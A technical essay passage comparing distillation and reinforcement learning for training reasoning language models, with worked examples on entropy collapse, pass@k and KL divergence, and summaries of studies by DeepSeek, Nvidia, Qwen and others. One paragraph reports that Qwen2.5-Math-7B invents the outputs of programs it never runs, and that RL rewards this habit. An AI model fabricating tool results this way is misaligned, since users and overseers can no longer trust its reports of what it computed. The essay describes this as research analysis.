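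This argument has some merit. By Bay and Yearick's formula, a group with one success in 16 has a multiplier of 0.24, about half the 0.5 of an evenly split group. But that is still substantial, and these attempts come from the RL run itself, so GRPO has already had a chance to learn from them. The larger agent scores 88.6% on BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find online, but that result is for the whole system, so we can't tell from it how much the alternation contributed.

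Larger groups are one way to train on hard problems without distillation. If the model's chance $p$ of solving a problem is 0.1%, a group of 512 samples contains a correct answer 40% of the time, but it requires 32 times as much sampling as a group of 16. Training on easier problems can also raise $p$ on harder ones, an effect not included in the calculation.

### Loss of variety

RL also tends to make a model's answers more alike. The usual measure of variety is policy entropy, which *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, defines as

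$$H(\pi) = -\sum_{y} \pi(y \mid x)\log \pi(y \mid x)$$

The same formula applies to whole answers and to the choice of the next token. If a model gives two tokens a 50% chance each, the entropy of that choice is 0.69. If it gives one token 99% and the other 1%, the entropy is 0.06. Researchers call a steep, lasting fall in entropy "entropy collapse".

A small example shows why RL pushes entropy down. Suppose a model has three approaches to a problem. It uses approach A 60% of the time and B 10% of the time, and both always work. It uses C the remaining 30% of the time, and C always fails. The average reward is 0.7. If we treat the choice of approach as a single decision, the expected update to each approach's log-weight is its probability times the difference between its reward and the average:

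- A: $0.6 \times (1 - 0.7) = +0.18$
- B: $0.1 \times (1 - 0.7) = +0.03$
- C: $0.3 \times (0 - 0.7) = -0.21$

A and B are both always right, but A gains six times as much because the model samples it six times as often. After one such update and rescaling, A has 67%, B has 9.7% and C has 23%. B's share has fallen despite its correct answers, and entropy has dropped from 0.90 to 0.83. Real updates act on weights that all tokens share, but they also tend to favour whatever is already common.

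Two papers attribute the entropy collapse to what the model learns from successful answers. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) finds, in theory and in experiments, that tokens with positive advantages are the main cause. It also finds that models with a more severe collapse are worse calibrated, so their confidence matches their accuracy less well. *UloRL* (2025) narrows the cause to tokens in correct answers that the model already predicts with high probability. In its experiments on three models, entropy fell gradually under ordinary training but rose when the update excluded these tokens.

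Collapse matters for GRPO because 16 answers that follow nearly the same path are usually all correct or all wrong, which gives no training signal. The model then has few new solutions to learn from, even if it once had some chance of finding them.

It is less clear that distillation restores variety. A student that fitted its teacher's answers perfectly would be just as repetitive as the teacher. Going back to the base model helps only if the student learns the methods without also copying the narrow distribution, or if the developer selects for variety, for example by capping the number of answers per problem. There is slight evidence from R1 that distillation can restore variety, because DeepSeek had to lower the sampling temperature for the second RL stage to keep the text coherent. A model whose entropy had collapsed should stay coherent at a high temperature, so the second SFT stage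 may have left a fairly broad distribution. However, this is a guess based on one temperature setting, and variety is not useful if the text is incoherent.

### Prolonged reinforcement learning

A developer can also try to prevent collapse within RL, but the simplest fixes don't work very well. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) cites earlier findings that a higher sampling temperature only delays the collapse, and the survey reports that a fixed entropy term in the loss isn't enough to prevent it either.

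Nvidia combined several measures in *Scaling Up RL* (2025), an account of a long RL project on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The training data contained 136,000 problems in mathematics, coding, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. Training took about 16,000 GPU-hours on 32 GPUs, or roughly three weeks. Nvidia changed GRPO in four ways:

1. It raised the upper clipping limit from the usual 0.2 to 0.4. With a limit of 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before clipping removes any further gain. The higher limit gives rare tokens more room.
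2. It dropped problems that the model always or never solved.
3. It kept a small drift penalty, with $\beta = 0.0001$.
4. When scores fell or levelled off, it replaced the reference copy with a recent checkpoint and cleared the optimizer's state (the running averages of past updates that set the size of the next one). Nvidia calls this a hard reset.

As the model moves away from the reference copy, the drift penalty grows until it dominates the loss and the model hardly changes. The hard reset deals with this problem. DeepSeek took a similar step when it regularly replaced R1-Zero's reference copy.

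The project consisted of eight runs, each continuing from the one before:

| Run | Change | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Four domains, answers of up to about 8,000 tokens | Scores rise, then fall near the end |
| 2 | Hard reset, same settings | Scores rise again |
| 3 | Instruction-following data added | The model starts repeating answers without stopping |
| 4–5 | Penalty for answers that don't end properly | Scores improve, then level off |
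| 6–7 | 32 answers per problem instead of 16, two hard resets | Scores rise again |
| 8 | Answers of up to about 16,000 tokens, 16 per problem | Small gains in hard mathematics, larger ones elsewhere |

When Nvidia extended run 1, the score on Codeforces problems dropped sharply. In run 2, with a hard reset and otherwise the same settings, the model kept improving. So a model can still improve with more RL after a run stalls, and in this case it didn't need new SFT data. The runs after that are harder to interpret because Nvidia also changed other settings.

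Over the whole project, average scores rose by about 15 points in mathematics, 14 in coding and 55 on logic puzzles. The puzzle figure overstates the gain in reasoning because the starting model put its answers in a box instead of the tags the puzzles required. It failed even simple arithmetic until it learned the format.

Nvidia's evidence applies only to the second distillation stage, because DeepSeek had already trained the starting model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, on its large SFT dataset. Even after long RL, the model made little progress on some of the more difficult puzzle categories. Nvidia suggests that the model lacked the basic skills or background knowledge and may need more fine-tuning data first, which is roughly what the sparse-reward calculation would predict.

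*BroRL* (2025) continues the same approach, which it calls ProRL, from 3,000 steps, where progress had stalled. Further training with 16 answers per question raised the average mathematics score from 61.69 to 62.08, but it then slipped to 62.02. With 512 answers per question, the score reached 62.85 after 134 steps. Code scores rose by 1.48 points with 512 answers and 0.74 with 16. Scores on a set of logic puzzles rose by over 1.5 points with 512 answers and hardly at all with 16. Sampling more answers restarted progress, but the gains are small, and each question requires 32 times as many sampled answers. *BroRL* compares two ways of continuing RL, so it doesn't show whether a distillation stage would have done better for the same money.

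### Cleaning up and combining domains

RL improves what the reward measures but can make other qualities worse. R1-Zero, for example, mixed languages in its reasoning traces. A distillation stage lets the developer discard bad traces before another model learns from them.

How much this matters depends on how bad the traces are. *OpenVLThinker* (Deng, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to reason about images. The first teacher was a text-only model that read captions in place of the pictures and often wrote long, repetitive traces. The starting model scored 68.5% on MathVista, a benchmark of mathematics questions with images. SFT on the teacher's correct but otherwise unfiltered traces cut the score to 48.4%. Removing traces of more than 500 words brought it to 55.0%, and cutting out the repeated reflections brought it to 62.5%, recovering 14 of the 20 lost points.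 Captions leave out much of the picture, so these traces were unusually poor, and the effect would probably be smaller with a better teacher.

Rewards can also do some of this cleaning. DeepSeek used a language reward, and in runs 4 and 5 Nvidia penalized answers that never ended. But training then has to balance such a reward against the reward for correct answers. A filter only has to run once over a finished dataset, so its checks can also be slower. In *Iris*, for example, a language model judges each step of the teacher's attempts, and the SFT loss skips steps judged poor, up to a tenth of the steps in an attempt.

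The case for combining domains is easier to accept, because SFT can use examples from many domains at once, however they were produced. Nvidia could train on five domains in a single RL run because a program could score all of them. Creative writing has no such score, so DeepSeek covered it with SFT and kept RL on preference rewards short. A program can check software engineering by running tests, but *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the tests take so long that DeepSeek made little use of large-scale RL there. The paper suggests rejection sampling on software engineering data as one remedy for future versions.

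### Restarting or continuing

None of this requires a developer to discard the RL checkpoint's weights, since the developer could also train the checkpoint itself on a filtered dataset that covers many domains. Developers disagree about whether to keep the weights.

*CUA-Master* (2026), on agents that operate a computer, starts every SFT iteration from the same base checkpoint and adds the new data to the old. The stated reason is to avoid "optimization drift", following earlier work on such agents. This plausibly means that small faults build up in the weights over successive stages, and that restarting from the base checkpoint avoids them. AllSpark Team instead resumes RL from the model it has just fine-tuned. *CUA-Master* also leaves RL to the end, to get past the plateau that SFT reaches.

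*GLM-4.5* (2025), the technical report on a Chinese model trained partly as an agent, gives a different reason: RL on agent tasks is slow. The developer therefore runs RL until it plateaus or reaches a set number of steps, then replaces the original cold-start data with the RL-trained model's answers. Training on these answers gives a better SFT model, and RL resumes from that model on harder tasks.

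The new SFT model is better than the old one, but deciding whether to restart requires a comparison with raising the difficulty and continuing from the RL-trained model. *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), on a vision-language model from ByteDance, also lacks this comparison. It observes that a stronger SFT starting point leads to a stronger model after RL, which is a good reason to improve the cold-start data when restarting but isn't evidence that restarting beats continuing.

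### Earlier loops

Training on a model's own best outputs is older than reasoning models. Anthony, Tian and Barber introduced expert iteration in 2017 and used it to train a network to play the board game Hex. A tree search guided by the network found better moves than the network could alone. The network then learned to imitate those moves, which made the next search stronger.

STaR, from Zelikman and colleagues in 2022, applied a similar loop to written reasoning. The model wrote a rationale for each question, and the researchers fine-tuned on the rationales that led to correct answers. If the model got a question wrong, they gave it the correct answer as a hint and asked for a rationale that reached it, an early remedy for sparse reward. Each round of fine-tuning restarted from the original model. In 2023, Gulcehre and colleagues at Google DeepMind published ReST, which they applied to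 machine translation. They sampled a large set of outputs, fine-tuned several times on those above a reward threshold, raising the threshold each time, and then sampled again.

These loops imitate selected outputs and discard the rest. An RL stage also makes wrong answers less probable, and it samples new answers throughout training instead of once per round. In a pipeline like R1's, the RL run plays the role that tree search played in expert iteration, producing better solutions for the next model to imitate.

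### The number of rounds

*Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023) tested how the number of rounds affects results. Its method, a successor to ReST, also restarted from the base model each round. Mathematics scores kept improving with further rounds. In coding, most of the gain came in the first round, and a second made the results worse. Each round consisted of sampling, filtering and fine-tuning, so the finding may not apply to pipelines with a long RL stage in each round.

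*OpenVLThinker* comes closer to answering this question. Deng and colleagues ran three rounds of SFT and GRPO, restarting from the original model each time. The MathVista scores after each round's RL stage were 65.6%, 69.4% and 70.2%. The gain fell from 3.8 points in the second round to 0.8 in the third, which looks like diminishing returns.

But the starting model had already scored 68.5%. The first round lowered that score by 2.9 points. Most of the second round's gain made up for this loss, and the model finished that round 0.9 points above its starting score. The net gain after three rounds is 1.7 points, or about 17 questions on MathVista's usual test set of 1,000, which is not far outside sampling error. Gains on two other benchmarks were between 1 and 2 points.

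The rounds also used different training data. The first used 25,000 traces from the text-only teacher, while the later ones used 5,000 each from models that could see the images. A better teacher could explain much of the improvement in round two, when the score after SFT rose from 62.5% to 66.1%. The early version of the paper, from March 2025, has no control run that applies GRPO directly to the starting model. Since that model scored six points higher than the first SFT model, RL alone might have done as well or better.

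Other evidence on the number of rounds is more limited. ByteDance put Seed1.5-VL through four rounds, adding correct answers to new and harder prompts each time, and reports "consistent improvements". In R1, the second round added about 6 points on AIME, far less than the first, though a model that already scores 74% has less room to improve. Instead of fixing the number of rounds, AllSpark Team proposes stopping when there are few questions left in its pool of those that the model can solve but usually doesn't. This pool will shrink as the model improves. It would also shrink if the model's answers became too uniform, so a small pool doesn't necessarily mean that the model has learned all it can.

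*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to RL training, recommends that developers with little computing power use one SFT stage and one RL stage, and says they lose little by simplifying this way. It doesn't report an experiment that compares one round with two.

No study discussed here isolates the effect of the restart. A fair test would take one stalled RL checkpoint and compare three options, using the same number of GPU-hours for each: more RL after a hard reset, SFT on the checkpoint's own filtered answers followed by RL, and SFT of the base model on those same answers followed by RL. The total would have to include the GPU-hours used for sampling and filtering. A university group could easily run this test on a model the size of Nvidia's 1.5-billion-parameter one.

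## What does each method add to a model's ability?

Published comparisons disagree about whether distillation or RL improves reasoning more. DeepSeek ran one of the best-known comparisons on a base model with 32 billion parameters from Alibaba's Qwen family. It trained one copy by RL alone, for more than 10,000 steps on mathematics, coding and science problems. It trained another copy by SFT alone, on the dataset of about 800,000 examples that it had built for R1. *DeepSeek-R1* gives these pass@1 scores, in percent:

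| Benchmark | RL alone | Distillation alone |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 47.0 | 72.6 |
| MATH-500 | 91.6 | 94.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | 55.0 | 62.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | 40.2 | 57.2 |

The distilled model scores higher on all four benchmarks, and its lead on AIME equals nearly eight of the 30 problems. DeepSeek concluded that small models learn very well from a stronger model's traces, whereas RL on a small model takes enormous computing power and may still give a worse result. *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (2025) also describes distillation as cheaper and notably more effective than RL for smaller, less capable models.

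Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, found the opposite for seven of eight base models. They used the same questions for both methods, with GRPO for RL and one teacher trace per question for distillation. The teacher was usually a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model already trained with RL. The table shows single-attempt accuracy, averaged over GSM8K (school-level word problems) and two sets of competition problems, Minerva Math and MATH-500.

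| Base model | Before training | Distillation | RL | Distillation, then RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 24.3 | 35.8 | 40.3 | 41.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 34.5 | 61.1 | 64.6 | 65.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 64.5 | 71.6 | 72.6 | 73.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.0 | 80.1 | 82.2 | – |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65.2 | 84.7 | 79.3 | – |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2.2 | 19.8 | 24.3 | 30.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.1 | 36.6 | 64.7 | – |
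| Gemma 2B | 10.6 | 13.5 | 14.7 | 21.5 |

The last column has gaps because the team lacked the resources to run RL on models with more than 3 billion parameters. For those larger models, it used RL checkpoints that another project had released.

The combination scored highest in all five models trained with both methods. On the Qwen models it beat RL alone by only 0.5 to 1.3 points, which is too small a margin to mean much. On Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma the margin was 6 to 7 points. The combined models also had more training in total, and no model was trained for longer with RL alone as a comparison, so some of the margin may come from the extra training.

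Qwen2.5-Math-7B is the exception. This base model often answers a mathematics question by writing a Python program and then making up the program's output. The invented output is correct often enough for RL to reinforce the habit. Distillation removed the habit because the teacher's traces contained no code. RL also removed it from the ordinary Qwen2.5-7B, which rarely got answers right this way. RL can only select among strategies a model already has, and it keeps a poor one that happens to earn rewards.

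### Why the comparisons disagree

The two distillation experiments used very different teachers and amounts of data. DeepSeek's teacher was R1, with 671 billion parameters, and its student was trained on about 800,000 examples. Javaheri and colleagues used a much smaller teacher and, for the weaker students, about 8,000 questions with one trace each. Using the same questions for both methods doesn't equalise the computation, because RL samples many answers to each question and SFT trains on one.

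The quality of the RL run also matters, and can determine whether RL or distillation scores higher on the same base model. In a larger-scale check, Javaheri and colleagues tested three published models built on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen base. One trained on R1's traces averaged 91.4% on the three test sets. A model trained with a strong RL recipe called DAPO scored 93.6%, and one trained with a weaker RL recipe, possibly on questions that were too easy, scored 85.1%.

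These tests also cut answers off at 2,048 tokens, which probably hurts models that learned to reason at length. The mathematics examples in R1's SFT dataset average 6,094 tokens. Truncation could explain why the R1-distilled model scored 90.2% on MATH-500 in this check, below the 94.3% that DeepSeek measured for its distilled 32-billion-parameter model.

The same limit makes another result harder to interpret. When the team distilled Qwen2.5-7B from a newer reasoning model, Qwen3-14B, the average score fell from 80.1% to 54.4%. The paper cites earlier findings that student models learn poorly from much more capable teachers. But the student would also score badly if it had copied a long-winded style and reached the limit before finishing its answers.

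The team tried to improve its distillation runs. Harder questions added up to 2 points for the smallest Qwen model. More traces per question or more passes through the data slightly reduced the scores. Keeping only correct traces added about a point at best. In the detailed scores, however, the 1.5-billion-parameter student scored 42.9% with filtered traces and 61.1% with unfiltered ones, an odd gap that the text doesn't explain. None of these changes made distillation beat RL on the models where the team tried them.

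### One attempt and many attempts

*Defenses Against Stealing Reasoning Must Consider the Reasoning Boundary* (ICML 2026) proposes a way to reconcile the conflicting results. It argues that RL does more to raise a model's chance of solving a problem in a single attempt, while distillation more efficiently extends the reasoning boundary, the set of problems the model can solve given many attempts.

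Javaheri and colleagues make the same argument based on their measurements. They sampled 256 answers to every test question from versions of Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma 2B, at temperature 1, and computed pass@k for k up to 128. RL gave a higher pass@1 than distillation but a lower pass@k when k was large. Distillation followed by RL gave the highest pass@1 and, in some cases, a higher pass@k as well.

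This account alone doesn't explain DeepSeek's result, since all of DeepSeek's scores are pass@1 and distillation won every time. But the difficulty of the test problems may explain it. On problems that a base model almost never solves, a strong teacher's traces can help far more than RL, so a wider boundary raises even pass@1. On easier problems, the base model can usually already reach a solution, so the score depends on how reliably the trained model picks it. DeepSeek's scores fit this explanation, since distillation led by 2.7 points on MATH-500 and by 25.6 on the much harder AIME.

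A low score before training doesn't necessarily mean that the problems lie outside the boundary. RL raised Llama-3.1-8B's score from 16.1% to 64.7%. Base models' scores also depend on how researchers ask the question. For example, the same paper reports 2.2% for Llama-3.2-3B in one experiment and 12.1% in another. Some of the improvement in such models comes from learning to give an answer at all.

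An invented example shows why the boundary matters for a pipeline with an RL stage still to come. Take ten problems and two students. Student A always solves four of the problems and never solves the other six. Student B solves nine of them 10% of the time each and never solves the tenth. On each of B's nine problems, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is $1 - 0.9^k$, so its average over all ten problems is

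$$\text{pass@}k = 0.9 \times (1 - 0.9^k)$$

| Attempts per problem | Student A | Student B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 9% |
| 5 | 40% | 37% |
| 6 | 40% | 42% |
| 16 | 40% | 73% |
| 64 | 40% | 90% |

A test with one attempt per problem would favor A, which scores more than four times as high as B. But if both students are then trained using GRPO with groups of 16 answers, A gets no training signal, because its answers to any one problem are all correct or all wrong. For B, the chance that a group contains at least one correct answer is $1 - 0.9^{16}$, or 81%, on each of nine problems, so on average about seven of the ten problems give a training signal in each pass. If RL eventually makes B reliable on the nine problems it can solve, B ends at 90% while A stays at 40%.

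This example is simplified. A might succeed once in 5,000 attempts rather than never, and training on other problems could raise that rate. RL also doesn't always make a rare success reliable. B is more likely to benefit from RL because its successes, though rare, are frequent enough to turn up during training.

That last condition limits how large k can usefully be. Suppose a third student solves the same nine problems only 0.1% of the time. Its pass@64 is below 6%, but with 4,096 attempts it reaches 88.5%, about as good as B. At that rate, groups of 16 answers rarely contain a success, so a short RL run would have few correct answers to reinforce. For choosing a starting point, k should be roughly the number of answers that RL will draw per problem. That number was about 26 in R1-Zero's run, which drew 16 answers per question and made 1.6 passes through the data.

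One of Javaheri and colleagues' experiments shows this kind of exchange in its second round. Llama-3.2-3B had reached 30.5% after distillation and RL. A second distillation stage, on harder questions, cut its score to 25.0%, and another RL stage then raised it to 32.3%. A developer who tested the model just after the second distillation stage would have thought the stage a mistake. However, the final score is only 1.8 points above the first round's, and without a run that went directly from the first RL stage to RL on the harder questions, we can't tell whether the second distillation stage helped.

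### Forward and reverse KL divergence

RL beats distillation at some things, even though it provides less information per answer. A reward of 1 or 0 carries at most one bit, while estimates for a supervised example range from tens to thousands of bits. But much of the information in a supervised example concerns wording and layout, which have little to do with whether the answer is correct.

The theoretical explanation uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Its value depends on the order of the two distributions. Write $p_T(y)$ for the probability that the teacher gives answer $y$ to some question, and $p_S(y)$ for the student's probability. The forward KL divergence is

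$$D_{\text{KL}}(p_T \,\|\, p_S) = \sum_y p_T(y) \log \frac{p_T(y)}{p_S(y)}$$

and the reverse KL divergence is

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p_S \,\|\, p_T) = \sum_y p_S(y) \log \frac{p_S(y)}{p_T(y)}$$

The forward KL divergence weights each answer by how often the teacher gives it. It becomes very large if the student almost never gives an answer that is common for the teacher, so a student that minimises it has to cover the teacher's whole range. Researchers call this mode-covering, where a mode is a peak of the distribution. The reverse KL divergence weights each answer by how often the student gives it. It becomes large if the student gives answers that the teacher wouldn't, but rises little if the student leaves out some of the teacher's answers. Researchers call this behaviour mode-seeking.

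SFT on a teacher's answers minimises the forward version. Splitting the logarithm gives

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p_T \,\|\, p_S) = -\sum_y p_T(y)\log p_S(y) \;-\; H(p_T)$$

where $H(p_T)$ is the teacher's entropy. Training the student doesn't change the teacher, so the second term is fixed. The first term is the student's average negative log-probability over answers drawn from the teacher, which is the SFT loss apart from the averaging over tokens. A finite set of sampled answers gives a noisy but unbiased estimate of its gradient. This assumes that the developer samples the teacher at temperature 1 and keeps every answer. With rejection sampling, the student learns to cover the teacher's correct answers instead of all its answers.

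For RL, Javaheri and colleagues adapt an older result by Levine. Imagine a nearly perfect teacher whose probability for each answer depends only on the reward:

$$p^*(y) = \frac{e^{\alpha r(y)}}{Z}$$

The reward $r(y)$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each correct answer is $e^\alpha$ times as likely as each wrong one, so a large $\alpha$ describes a teacher that hardly ever makes a mistake. Substituting $p^*$ for the teacher in the reverse divergence gives

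$$D_{\text{KL}}(p_S \,\|\, p^*) = -\alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{p_S}[r] + \log Z - H(p_S)$$

Since $Z$ doesn't depend on the student, minimising this divergence is the same as maximising $\mathbb{E}_{p_S}[r] + \frac{1}{\alpha}H(p_S)$. This is a standard RL objective, the expected reward plus a bonus for varied answers. So RL with an entropy bonus minimises the reverse KL divergence from an imaginary, almost perfect teacher.

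A small example shows what the two divergences favour. Suppose that a teacher solves a problem by algebra 49% of the time and by geometry 49% of the time, and both methods work. The other 2% of its answers mix the two methods and are wrong. A student that could copy the teacher exactly would have a divergence of zero in both directions. But suppose that training can only produce one of two imperfect students:

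| | Algebra | Muddled mixture | Geometry | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 49% | 2% | 49% | – | – |
| Broad student | 30% | 40% | 30% | 0.42 | 0.90 |
| Narrow student | 97% | 2% | 1% | 1.57 | 0.62 |

The forward divergence is lower for the broad student. Nearly all of the narrow student's forward divergence comes from geometry, which adds $0.49 \times \log(0.49/0.01) = 1.91$ because the teacher uses it 49 times as often as the narrow student does. The reverse divergence is lower for the narrow student, because the broad student's muddled answers add $0.40 \times \log(0.40/0.02) = 1.20$, while the narrow student's rare use of geometry adds almost nothing.

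On this problem the narrow student is right 98% of the time and the broad one 60%. If both then get a problem that only geometry can solve, and choose their methods as before, the broad student has a 99.7% chance of trying geometry at least once in 16 attempts, and the narrow one has a 15% chance. So the narrow student has the better pass@1 on the first problem, and the broad student has the better pass@16 on the second.

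The theory explains less than the two terms suggest. Most RL recipes for reasoning, including R1's, have no entropy bonus, which corresponds to an infinite $\alpha$. Under that objective, a model that always uses one correct method scores the same as a model that uses ten, since both earn the full reward. RL narrows a model's range in practice because sampling favours approaches that are already common, as in the earlier example with approaches A, B and C. A different sampling scheme could weaken this narrowing without changing the objective.

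The RL result also compares the student with an imaginary teacher that can produce every correct answer, while the SFT result compares it with a real teacher that favors some solutions and lacks others. A student that learns the full range of a real teacher's solutions gains new ones only if the teacher has some that the student lacks. This is more likely with a stronger outside model than with an earlier checkpoint from the same project. Javaheri and colleagues call their own explanation of the pass@k results speculative.

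### Whether reinforcement learning extends the boundary

Researchers still dispute whether RL extends the boundary less than distillation does or not at all. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argue that it doesn't extend it at all. They compared models before and after RL in mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. The mathematics tests covered Qwen base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and a Llama model with 8 billion. The RL-trained models scored higher with one attempt per problem, but the models without RL overtook them on every benchmark when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points with 128 attempts.

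During one training run, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell steadily. The choice of RL algorithm made little difference. Yue and colleagues tried six, including PPO and GRPO, and for each one subtracted the trained model's pass@1 from the base model's pass@256. The gap was between 42.6 and 43.9 points on the main test set. So with all six, the trained model still did not reliably solve most of the problems that the base model solved only occasionally.

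A wrong derivation can end in the right number, so base models could reach their high pass@k by guessing. The team checked for this by hand, using GSM8K problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time but at least once. The base model had a valid derivation for 24 out of 25 of these problems, and the RL-trained model for 23 out of 25. Guessing is nearly impossible in the coding tests, where a program has to pass every test case, and the pass@k curves there looked much the same.

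Loss of variety explains only part of the decline. When the team raised the RL-trained model's sampling temperature until its answers were as varied as the base model's, its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. When they added a penalty for drifting from the starting model, with the same weight as in R1's recipe (0.001), pass@1 stayed about the same and pass@128 was much lower. The penalty is meant to keep the model close to its base, but in GRPO it is a reverse KL divergence from the reference copy, which does little to stop the model from dropping the base model's rarer methods.

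The evidence is weaker for the further claim that every reasoning path of an RL-trained model already exists in its base model. On AIME 2024, the base model solved almost all the problems that the RL-trained model solved, but the benchmark is small.

The other evidence is perplexity, which measures how unlikely a text is under a model and equals $e^{L}$, where $L$ is the model's SFT loss on that text. The RL-trained model's answers had low perplexity under the base model, which suggests that the base model could easily have written them. The test used 16 answers to each of just two problems. Perplexity is also an average over tokens, so it can be low even when the base model would hardly ever take a decisive step. If a base model gives each of 1,000 tokens a probability of 0.8, the perplexity is 1.25. Lowering the probability of one of those tokens to one in a million raises the perplexity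 only to 1.27.

Yue and colleagues report the opposite pattern for distillation: a model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1 had a clearly higher pass@k than its base model at every value of k. They conclude that distillation introduces new reasoning patterns, while RL uses only those the base model already has. But they tested only one distilled model, and its base was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which tends to invent program outputs. R1 is also far larger than the student. The pass@k measurements by Javaheri and colleagues on three other base models are therefore a useful confirmation, even though those models are small.

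*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) responds with a method that first uses pass@k to find problems at the boundary of a model's ability. A teacher then gives guidance on problems near or beyond that boundary, and RL makes the newly learned reasoning reliable. Pass@1 and pass@256 both rose across Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek base models.

Despite the title, this result does little to contradict the finding about plain RL. The new reasoning comes from the teacher's guidance and RL consolidates it, as the ICML paper also describes. A counterexample would have to raise pass@k above the base model's at large k without a teacher. More RL, as in Nvidia's prolonged runs, might do this, since learning to solve one problem reliably could bring a harder one within reach. Yue and colleagues leave this open. Many of the RL-trained models in their mathematics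 tests had trained only on GSM8K and the MATH training set, which are far less varied than the problems used to train R1-Zero.

The dispute also depends on what counts as being able to solve a problem. Random typing would produce a correct proof given enough attempts, so the limit of what a model can solve has to be defined for a particular number of attempts. A base model that succeeds once in 200 attempts is useful only to someone who can check all 200 answers. If training raises that success rate from 0.5% to 50%, the model has in practice gained a new ability for a user who asks once. The rare successes still matter a great deal to a developer planning the next round of training, because rejection sampling and RL both include a way to check answers.

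### Do scores after SFT predict scores after RL?

If the boundary matters more than accuracy for the RL stage, a developer who picks the SFT model with the best accuracy will sometimes start RL from the wrong model. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*. They trained hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters, first by SFT and then by GRPO, and measured them on seven mathematics benchmarks with up to 256 attempts per problem. The project took more than a million GPU-hours, about seven times what DeepSeek reports for R1 and R1-Zero together.

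In one set of models, all versions of Llama3-8B-Instruct with different SFT training, accuracy after SFT explained 43% of the variation in accuracy after RL (linear fit, $R^2 = 0.43$). A model's SFT score is therefore somewhat informative about its final accuracy, but it leaves more than half of the variation unexplained.

Repeating training examples is one way to get a misleading SFT score. When Mistral-NeMo, a 12-billion-parameter model, was trained repeatedly on the same examples, its accuracy after SFT rose for up to four passes through the data, but its accuracy after RL stopped improving after two. For a Qwen3 model, repeated SFT raised accuracy well above the base model's, but accuracy after RL got worse, and applying RL directly to the base model would have been better.

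Short examples have a similar effect. They resemble what the model would write anyway, so it learns them quickly, and accuracy rises faster during SFT than with a random selection. After RL, however, the models trained on the shortest examples were significantly less accurate than those trained on a random selection. This is awkward for developers because many methods for selecting SFT data favour examples that a model finds natural or easy. Such data tends to produce a model like student A, which is reliable on familiar problems but has little room to improve through RL.

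However, for the same SFT budget, two passes through half of the examples usually work better than one pass through all of them, even though the model sees less variety. This is true both before and after RL. A model apparently needs to see an example more than once to learn much from it, and repetition becomes harmful only after more passes.

Kang and colleagues propose two better predictors. One is the loss on reasoning examples held out from training. This loss eventually rises during SFT, even while benchmark accuracy is still improving, which is a sign that the model is memorising its examples. Models with a higher loss gained less from RL. The team suggests discarding any SFT model that has both lower accuracy and a higher held-out loss than another candidate.

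The other predictor is pass@k at large k. GRPO largely teaches a model to solve in one attempt problems it could already solve in many, so pass@k before RL estimates how much RL can improve single-attempt accuracy. Using the two predictors instead of accuracy after SFT raised both $R^2$ and the rank correlation between predicted and actual results by up to 0.5 in the settings tested.

The held-out loss takes much less compute to measure than pass@k, because it needs one pass over existing text instead of hundreds of sampled answers per problem. But it works best for comparing models trained on the same kind of data. A student that learned from one teacher's traces will usually have a high loss on a second teacher's text simply because the style is different. To compare students of different teachers, a developer would probably have to measure pass@k.

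## How have laboratories arranged the rounds since DeepSeek-R1?

In both of R1's rounds, a model from the same project generated traces, the base model learned from them by SFT, and RL came last. Developers have since changed each of these steps. Some distill a large model into smaller ones, and others distill several specialist models into one generalist. Several end with distillation instead of RL. Many have changed the distillation method so that the student no longer copies the teacher's text.

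### Large models teaching smaller ones

The Qwen team at Alibaba introduced what it calls strong-to-weak distillation with its Qwen3 family of language models. This avoids the expense of running the whole pipeline once for each model size. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes how a smaller Qwen3 model writes its own answers and learns to match the token probabilities of larger models.

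*Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) gives the order of stages for a later family, which also accepts images and video and ranges from 2 to 235 billion parameters. The smaller models go through four steps:

1. SFT on about 1.2 million examples, a third of them text only. Models meant to reason at length get examples with reasoning traces.
2. SFT on answers from stronger models. The Qwen team calls this off-policy distillation, because the student learns from text that it didn't write.
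3. On-policy distillation, in which the student writes the answers and learns to match the teacher's token probabilities.
4. RL, first on reasoning and then on general tasks.

The distillation data contained no images, yet the team reports significant gains in reasoning about both images and text. Much of what the student learned was therefore probably general reasoning.

DeepSeek trained the six small models it distilled from R1 with supervised fine-tuning but no reinforcement learning. Qwen's small models finish with reinforcement learning, so they can also improve beyond what they can learn from their teacher models.

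### How on-policy distillation works

After SFT on a teacher's traces, a student has to continue from its own mistakes, which those traces may never contain. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias.

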